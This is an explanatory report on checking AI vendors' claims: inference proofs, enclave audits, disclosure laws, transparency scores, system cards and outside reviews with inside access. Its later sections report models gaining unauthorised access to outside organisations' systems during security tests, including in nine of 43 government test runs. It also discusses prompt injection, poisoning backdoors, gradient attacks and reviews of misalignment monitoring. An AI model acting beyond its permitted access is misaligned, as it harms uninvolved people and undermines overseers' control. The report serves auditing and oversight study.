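A checker that has its own copy of the model can check a reply without a full cryptographic proof. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the service saves a compact record of the model's internal activity as it writes a reply. The checker then runs the finished text through its own copy and compares the result with the record. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the checker can process many tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about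 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

In its evaluation, TOPLOC detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms. It is therefore much better at detecting a compressed model than the text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained.

Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can run this check without trusting the company, but a customer of a closed model has no copy of the weights to compare with. The vendor could give a copy to a regulator or another reviewer, who could check replies for everyone. Customers would have to trust the reviewer to check honestly, and the vendor would have to trust the reviewer to keep the weights secret.

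Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a check that doesn't require a full copy. The vendor commits to its weights and to all the internal values it calculated for a reply. The checker picks one of the output values at random and asks for the values and weights that contributed to it. If the value *a*ⱼ depends on earlier values *a*ᵢ through weights *w*ᵢⱼ, it should satisfy

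*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where φ is a fixed function that the model uses. The checker repeats this calculation, picks one of the earlier values at random and checks that one in the same way, until it reaches the prompt.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing isolated values, but differences between models appeared mainly in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would often miss them. Checking a path through every layer avoids this problem, and the path ends at the prompt, which the vendor cannot alter. The vendor needs milliseconds to prepare such a proof, compared with minutes for a full proof.

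But the guarantee is weaker. The method aims to catch a vendor that uses a model with substantially different behaviour, so it may miss a lightly compressed copy. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values. The evidence for the method's security comes partly from experiments with Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, in which several attempts to forge the internal values failed. Someone may still find a better way to forge them.

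### Audits in sealed hardware

A vendor can avoid most of this mathematics if customers will trust a chip. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip measures the software that starts there and signs the measurements with a key that nobody can extract, producing a statement called an attestation.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to test a model without the vendor or the auditor revealing its secrets. The vendor loads encrypted weights, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and publishes only the overall result. The attestation links that result to digital fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program. Later, an enclave can run the same model for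 customers and attest that each reply came from the version the auditor tested.

This prevents the vendor from changing an answer during the audit or preparing for questions it hasn't seen, and the vendor loses the attestation if it switches models afterwards.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. The enclave could use only an ordinary processor and had limited memory, so they compressed the weights to four bits each.

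| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, and would need 15 hours for a test that the graphics processor could finish in just over 8 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times, but by their own prices that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the graphics processor's. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a graphics processor. They expect an overhead of as little as five times on graphics processors with built-in enclaves, though they warn that the largest models won't fit on a single one.

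Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a vendor could have a compressed version of its model tested and offer the result as an approximation for the full model. The enclave can attest that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two are equally secure. Evertz and colleagues found with CodeLlama that compression can make a model much easier to attack or slightly harder. A security audit should therefore test the exact version that customers receive.

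People who rely on an attestation must also trust whoever made the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. Researchers have broken the protection of some enclaves, but an attestation identifies the software version, so customers can reject a version with a known weakness. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and letting customers choose which to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy, but a single broken enclave could then leak the weights and the test questions.

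### A certified test is not a secure model

Suppose the vendor has its model tested in an enclave on 500 doctored repair bills, and the model passes every time. The attestation is strong evidence that this model passed this test. By the rule of three, the model might still obey up to 0.6% of similar bills, and the test doesn't limit how often an attacker's best bill would succeed. The vendor may also have agreed to an easy test, so someone has to judge the quality of the questions that the attestation identifies.

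Proofs of individual replies have the same limitation. If poisoned training data planted a hidden trigger in the model, the vendor commits to weights that already contain it. When an attacker uses the trigger, the vendor can truthfully prove that the committed model produced the harmful reply. A proof would not have protected users of Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak either, because the attack worked without replacing the model. Copilot followed a stranger's instructions, and a proof would only have confirmed that it computed its answer correctly.

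Cryptography still makes ordinary security testing more valuable. The insurer's tests from March remain relevant in April if the vendor can prove it is still running the same model. When the model fails, the insurer can use the attestation to show a regulator which model gave the bad reply, and the vendor can't blame a different version. Testers can also build on what they know about one fixed model instead of starting again after every silent update.

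But a commitment to finished weights doesn't show where they came from. Godinot and colleagues mention a system that proves whether someone trained a decision tree fairly, but such trees are tiny compared with a language model. The insurer has to turn to the vendor's own documents to find out what data the vendor trained the assistant on and how it filtered that data.

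## What vendors publish and what the law makes them disclose

Outsiders depend mostly on what a vendor publishes to learn how it built a model. BIML thinks vendors publish far too little and wants governments to force them to disclose more. Gary McGraw told Farrow that a vendor should list what went into its model, as a food company lists ingredients, and explain how it fine-tuned the model. Customers could then ask why the vendor had used data from Reddit.

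BIML wants regulators to deal with foundation models first and applications later. According to Dark Reading, BIML wrote in its report that it is folly to control how people use these models without controlling how companies design them. In its press release, BIML asked for rules requiring vendors to disclose how they build their models, what data they use and how the models work.

Vendors could not fully meet the last demand. Farrow suggested that labelling the data would not help. McGraw replied that it would give "some idea about what the machine became", but conceded that it would not explain how the model works. Researchers know the theory and the code but still can't explain how a trained network does what it does.

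The comparison with food has another weakness, because an inspector can open a can and test the contents, while outsiders can recover only scattered passages of a language model's training text, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT. A recovered passage could expose a source that the vendor left off its list, but no number of passages could show that the list was complete. The list would also need a lot of detail to be useful for security, because an entry such as "public web pages" could be truthful and still cover the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

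### The guesswork about GPT-4

In 2024 BIML could not look up the size of GPT-4, the best-known model on the market. OpenAI's technical report on the model, published in March 2023, left out its size, the hardware, the computing power and how the dataset was built. McGraw got his figures by asking around, and they differ between his interviews with Farrow and with Decipher.

| | Farrow | Decipher |
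|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 trillion, for GPT-4 | 1.7 trillion, for "today's LLMs" |
| Training examples | 1.4 trillion, for GPT-4 | 14 trillion |
| Cost of training | $63 million | No figure |

The Farrow interview gives 1.4 trillion as both the number of parameters and the number of pieces of training data. These are different quantities, so one figure may be a mistake. McGraw also mentioned a higher estimate from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that a large language model costs $100 million or more on average.

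These differences have a large effect on any estimate of the computing power. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. If each training example is one token, the Farrow figures give about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the Decipher figures about 1.4 × 10²⁶, twelve times as many. Both estimates would be too high if GPT-4 were a mixture-of-experts model, because *N* should then count only the parameters used for each token.

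Another number in the Farrow interview is easier to check. Farrow mentioned 1.7 million GPU hours for training a model with 70 billion parameters. McGraw identified the model as Google's PaLM 2, but it was almost certainly Meta's Llama 2. Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU hours for the 70-billion-parameter version in its 2023 paper, whereas Google trained PaLM 2 on its own TPU chips and did not publish the model's size.

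Meta's figure also agrees with the rest of its paper. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The chips it used could perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported time, so they ran at about 43% of their peak speed, which is normal for a large training run. This check, which nobody could run on GPT-4, does not prove that the figures are true, but a company that invented one would have had to adjust the others to match.

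### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

The best measure of how much vendors disclose is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. For example, a company could earn points for naming its five largest sources of licensed data, the type and number of chips it used, or its policy on protecting whistleblowers.

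The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into dealing with the researchers.

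The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

| Subject | Indicators | Average score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other resources | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the models' economic effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good benchmark score comes from memorization.

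The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The researchers then made the test harder, so the drop that followed doesn't by itself show that companies became less transparent. They kept nine indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the change of criteria, and reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Companies that stopped publishing information are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

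A high score also shows only that a company has disclosed a lot. The researchers could not check most disclosures against the companies' records, so a plausible false figure would probably earn the same point as a true one. They gave points to companies that said they lacked information and named the supplier who had it, which is a fair way to score openness but doesn't give customers the information.

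### What a system card contains

When vendors release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do, how they tested it and which risks they found. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers subjects including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research and harmful requests. It also says that the two products are the same model with different safeguards, which an outsider would have struggled to establish by testing.

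Some of the results vendors publish are unflattering. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model, when working as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company had evaluated. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product, so admissions like these are more believable than praise.

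Vendors' published results still need careful reading. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so customers may see different refusal rates. It also wrote that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor on every prompt injection evaluation "we report". An insurer worried about doctored repair bills would want to know whether Anthropic ran any evaluations it did not report.

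Anthropic gives much less detail about its training data. In the Claude Fable 5 card, it described a "proprietary mix" of openly available web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic examples produced by other models. It cleaned and filtered this material using methods that included deduplication and classification. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones.

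The wording was similar in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the index, quotes the Claude 4 card as listing public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, and data generated inside the company. Anthropic earned a point for this because the indicator covered only how the company acquired data.

Anthropic publishes even less about architecture. On its Transparency Hub, the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 headed "Model architecture and training methodology" is two sentences long. In it, the company says that it pre-trained the model on large, diverse datasets and then trained it further to be a good assistant. The entry doesn't include the number of parameters or whether the network is a mixture of experts, so a customer could not tell from it whether the attack that Hayes and colleagues demonstrated on shared batches is relevant.

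Website owners can use their server logs to check one of Anthropic's statements about data. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* says that the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, does not enter password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt, a file in which owners state what crawlers may visit. The logs can show whether a crawler using that name follows these rules, but not which of the collected pages Anthropic used for training.

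### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly what this field calls foundation models, to document their models. The Act entitles different readers to different amounts of information.

| Reader | What the vendor must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content |
| Businesses that build on the model | Its capabilities and limits, architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data |
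| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Fuller technical documentation, including design choices, training methods, data selection, computing power and energy use |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and vendors have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were on the market before the duties began. Vendors of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce wider risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

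An insurer building its own claims assistant for the European market could ask for the documentation in the second row. That documentation would fill some of the boxes its analyst had to leave empty, although the Act lets vendors protect trade secrets.

The public summary comes closest to McGraw's list of ingredients. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the use of customers' data, any synthetic data and the largest web domains the vendor crawled, which for most companies means the top 10% by amount of content collected. The template is much vaguer about quantity. A vendor can place its text data in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Even so, it would have helped distinguish between the figures of 1.4 trillion and 14 trillion for GPT-4, which fall into different ranges.

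The summary for Claude Opus 5 shows how little a vendor can write under some of the headings. Anthropic (2026) was asked for a comprehensive description of the content and sources it had crawled. It answered that its crawlers "may be exposed to a wide variety of content", including most forms of public online data, which rules out almost nothing.

The collection period, from March 2024 to July 2026, is more useful because it gives customers a good reason to ask how Anthropic filtered what it collected. McGraw told Farrow that any collection of web pages made after 2021 is suspect because of the machine-written text in it. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of web pages contained such text by August 2026.

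### California's two laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company may redact trade secrets or details whose publication would endanger security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

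SB 53 also makes such documents somewhat better evidence, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation on the larger developers. But the law concerns disasters such as mass casualties. It doesn't require a vendor to disclose its training data, or how often its model follows instructions hidden in a document such as a repair bill.

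Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a model exceeds the threshold, because they can't measure how much computation the vendor used. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, so whether those models fall below its threshold depends on what he included. Anthropic refers in its recent system cards to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. Another vendor might count differently and publish less. McGraw's figures from one interview would put GPT-4 below the threshold, and those from the other would put it above.

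A separate California law, AB 2013, does cover training data. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. The essay *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* complains that Anthropic's answer amounts to the internet plus data the company bought. It accepts that vendors have competitive reasons to keep their exact sources private, but argues that this disclosure fails the spirit of the statute. Such answers are hard to challenge because the law asks for a "high-level" summary.

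### Five questions about Claude Fable 5.2

A customer could ask any vendor questions based on BIML's black-box risks. The table applies five of these questions to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The entries on data rely on the wording of the Fable 5 card because Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in that section.

| Question | Do the documents answer it? | What they provide |
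|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | In part | Broad categories in the system card; the EU summary must add the largest web domains |
| Would the vendor's filters have caught planted documents? | No | The names of two general methods, deduplication and classification |
| How much of the training text did machines write? | No | Confirmation that the mix includes synthetic data |
| Could the model have inherited flaws from another model? | In part | Confirmation that other models generated some of the data; the EU template asks for the names of any that are on the market |
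| How did the vendor decide that the model was fit for release? | Mostly | Detailed test results, including prompt injection and work by outside evaluators |

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. Readers can see the test results, but he complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then, in his view, decides largely by feel.

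The documents are therefore most informative about behaviour, which the insurer could test itself, and least informative about filters and machine-written text, which it can't test.

### Why vendors keep secrets

OpenAI said it disclosed so little in its GPT-4 report because of competition and safety. Vendors also worry about theft, but the information BIML wants would not help a thief much. Stealing a model requires its weights, which a list of data sources does not contain. A competitor can imitate a model by training on its answers, which anyone with an account can collect. Detailed descriptions of a vendor's security are more sensitive because they could show an attacker where to start.

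The competitive argument is stronger. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare ways of mixing real and synthetic text, so a published recipe could save a rival a lot of expensive work. A list of sources without their proportions would give away less. Wan and colleagues found that IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, which shows that a business can survive being this open. But IBM doesn't sell one of the leading models, so this is weak evidence of how much the same openness would hurt OpenAI.

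Some vendors seem to have no strong reason for withholding information. One company declined to join the index because it considered such transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, yet the three highest scorers all focus on business customers. Another said its staff were too busy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

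The risk of lawsuits also gives vendors a motive to withhold details of their training data, though they are less likely to state it publicly. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A complete list of the books in a training set could help authors sue, so a vendor has reason to be reluctant to publish one, but that is not a reason for the public to accept the secrecy.

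Disclosure could also help attackers. If a vendor named every website it collected, an attacker would know where to plant documents to poison the next model. But attackers can already guess many of the sites, and anyone who runs a website can check its logs for visits from a crawler such as ClaudeBot. Keeping filters secret probably protects a model more than keeping the list of sites secret, because an attacker who knew what a filter looked for could write poisoned documents that pass it. Security engineers generally hold that a defence should work even if the attacker knows its design, but few defences for language models meet that standard yet.

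Vendors therefore have a better case for withholding details of their filters and security from the public than for withholding the names of their main data sources. They have little case for withholding either from a reviewer who is bound to secrecy. The EU's rules roughly follow this pattern, requiring a short summary for the public and fuller documentation for the authorities. Even the fuller documentation is the vendor's account of its own work, and a regulator would need access to the data, the records or the staff to check it.

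## Reviews by outsiders who are given inside access

A few outsiders see material that vendors keep from the public. Some companies invite reviewers to read internal reports, government institutes test models with the usual safeguards switched off, and European law now lets officials demand access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs this kind of access. As far as they knew, outside audits of leading closed models had until then relied on black-box tests and limited documentation such as model cards.

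### The case for looking inside

They first argue that testers try only the inputs they think matter, and that these choices have often missed jailbreaks and backdoors.

Black-box testers also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so an attacker who gets past a filter reaches a model that no outsider has tested.

Even accurate results can mislead if the vendor knew the test questions and corrected only those answers. The model's explanations of its answers don't help much, because they often don't match the process that produced those answers.

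These points show that black-box tests have limits, but not that inside access does better. For that, Casper and colleagues turn to the tools that need the weights. The most important is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards a chosen failure. Suppose the insurer's system also reads photographs of damaged cars, each 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel. That makes 150,528 numbers. A reviewer with the weights gets the whole gradient by running the network once forwards and once backwards. Someone who sees only the output scores can estimate each entry as

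gradientᵢ ≈ [*L*(photo with number *i* raised by ε) − *L*(photo)] / ε,

where *L* measures how close the model is to failing and ε is a small change. The simplest version of this takes 150,529 queries for a single photograph. Cleverer methods take fewer, but they still approximate something that the weights give directly.

White-box access gives less of an advantage for text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box attacks on language models can compete with white-box ones, and that some of the most effective were prompts people wrote by hand. But researchers can use gradients to find a different kind of attack, strings of apparent nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to try. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings that researchers had developed on open models and then reused.

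A reviewer with the weights can also change the model's internal activity directly, without finding an input that would cause the same change. If the model still behaves well, that justifies more confidence in it, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no real input that would cause it.

Reviewers can also fine-tune a model to find out what a thief, or a customer who misuses the vendor's fine-tuning service, could do with it. Vendors train models not to use dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training.

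An outside reviewer who is given the training data can look for poisoned documents and trace a fault to its source. Internal test results show which tests the company has already run, so the reviewer can run others. Internal records show how managers responded to bad results.

All this makes a strong case that inside access permits more scrutiny, but whether black-box access is "insufficient" depends more on the question being asked. Aim Security did not need the weights to show that Copilot leaked private data, and Cen and Alur doubt that auditors often need access to everything. White-box methods are also immature. Casper and colleagues call thorough analysis of large networks an open challenge, so a reviewer who inspects the weights and finds nothing has not shown that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues also conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, which both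 sides could accept.

### Google's objection and the danger of leaks

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance "than direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

For language models, Google was partly right. The source code describes how the network is arranged and how to run it, but the model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. An insurer could read every line without learning how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in a repair bill, and it would learn much more by testing the model with 500 doctored bills. But code is the least informative thing a reviewer could ask for, and Google's claim does not cover access to weights, training data or internal test results. The claim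 is also limited to performance, and performance tests cannot show how a vendor filtered its data. A reviewer with inside access can also run all the black-box tests, so there is no need to choose between the two.

Leaks are a better reason for caution. If a reviewer's copy of the weights reached the internet, the vendor could not recall it, and anyone could train away the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection against leaks.

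One technical way to give reviewers inside access is to keep the weights on the vendor's servers. Reviewers send their analyses through a special interface and receive the results, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Alternatively, reviewers develop their program on a mock model and mock data supplied by the vendor, which then runs the program on the real ones. The interface must limit what it returns. For example, if it returns 0.6 as the product of a weight and an activation (the strength of an internal signal), a reviewer who knows that the activation is 2 can work out that the weight is 0.3. Seeing a small sample of the weights would do little harm, but with enough such requests a reviewer could rebuild the model. Vendors will sometimes object to a request, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling these disputes.

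Under physical protection, reviewers come to the vendor's premises, where they can work freely on machines they cannot copy from. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Legal protections would be modeled on financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality clauses, follow common standards and must avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a vendor's own researchers may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. These precautions can't rule out a leak, but a company that already trusts hundreds of employees with its secrets has a weak case for calling a few supervised reviewers too dangerous. The sealed enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues tested would protect secrets even better, but they suit tests written in advance, not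 open-ended searches.

### Four levels of assurance

Reviews called "audits" can differ greatly in what the reviewers saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's findings.

| Level | What it requires | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for leading AI generally |
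| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less on trust and examine the company's systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the lower levels, a company that leaves something out can still pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels, including to the model's internals, records of training and computing use, management documents, and interviews with staff. They suggest that an AI system could summarise any information that is too sensitive for the auditors to see directly.

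They also want every finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. A review of a company's management might remain valid for some time, but a review of a model's behaviour could become obsolete within days if a new model replaces it. Auditors could use cheap monitors like those that Chauvin and colleagues built to decide when to return.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work from it. This does not make the levels less useful as a description. The contributors also judged their own employers' work rather severely, since they placed the best existing practice on the lowest level.

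### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. It has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's safety claims. The best example of what inside access adds is its review of one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the company's models as of 15 July.

The section concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk of a resulting catastrophe is low. Much of the argument rests on three ideas: the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

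Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic left out of the public version. They did not have the wider access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators.

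The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the reviewers trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. The conclusion may therefore not hold for more capable models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being badly misaligned if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if both are true. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25%. If a later model is 80% likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 4%, sixteen times as high.

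Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This is a serious criticism, because a method that nearly always gives a result of "low" provides very little evidence that the risk is low. If an assessment would give that result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, then a result of "low" should raise the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

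The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic and could not have known it. No black-box test would have corrected the mistake either, because the monitoring covers how Anthropic's own staff and systems use its models.

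Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during the company's check before publication. The public still can't see the examples that changed the reviewers' minds.

### What other inside reviews have found

METR's earlier reviews found similar gaps between Anthropic's conclusions and its evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted copy, and it published separate reviews of the February and March versions so that readers could see the changes.

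In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

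Readers of a system card would not be able to detect a mistake like the one about the survey, because they see only a summary and have to assume the count is correct.

METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that it would be a cause for concern if the pace of development doubled from what it was before AI began to help, and that this had not yet happened.

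The two statements are compatible because they refer to different dates and starting points, and because a company can also speed up by hiring people and buying chips. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

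Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

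Preparing for an outside review can be as useful as the review itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts to show METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic might not have found it if no outside review had been planned. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Only the company could do a search on that scale, so readers have to trust both its account and its model's judgement.

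### Models without a public interface

Some of the models in these reviews were never on sale. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic staff "heavily used" an unreleased system called Model 2 to write software and generate training data, and that the company considered it a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Outsiders can't use any of the black-box methods on Model 2 because they can't send it a prompt, time its replies or compare its answers from one month to the next.

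Such models can still affect customers. If Model 2 generates flawed training data, a later commercial model may learn from it, which is one of the inherited risks on BIML's list. An internal agent with access to company systems could also do damage without involving any customer.

Reviews with inside access are therefore the only outside check on these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part, and METR says they withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But companies can decline to take part in such reviews.

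### A government test without the safeguards

Government institutes can often test models in ways that customers can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the institute had access to the model without the cyber safeguards in the company's general releases. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

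In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The figure applies to this task and setup, and is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in an office.

The result supports studying components separately. Someone testing the commercial product might have seen only the safeguards at work and learned nothing about how the model behaves without them. The result also shows that deeper access creates its own dangers. The test affected people who had nothing to do with it, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

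AISI published its findings on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's detailed assessment. The institute is publicly funded and has its own outlet for publishing. But Anthropic supplied the model and switched off the safeguards, and a company could refuse to do this if the government has no legal power to compel it.

### Access as a legal right

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the vendor's documents aren't enough to show whether the model complies with the law. The office may also investigate a model that could pose risks across the Union, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

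Each request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. A vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act therefore rejects the position Google took in 2021, though it mentions source code and not weights or training data. Officials could argue that "technical means" includes an interface for white-box analysis, but a vendor could dispute this.

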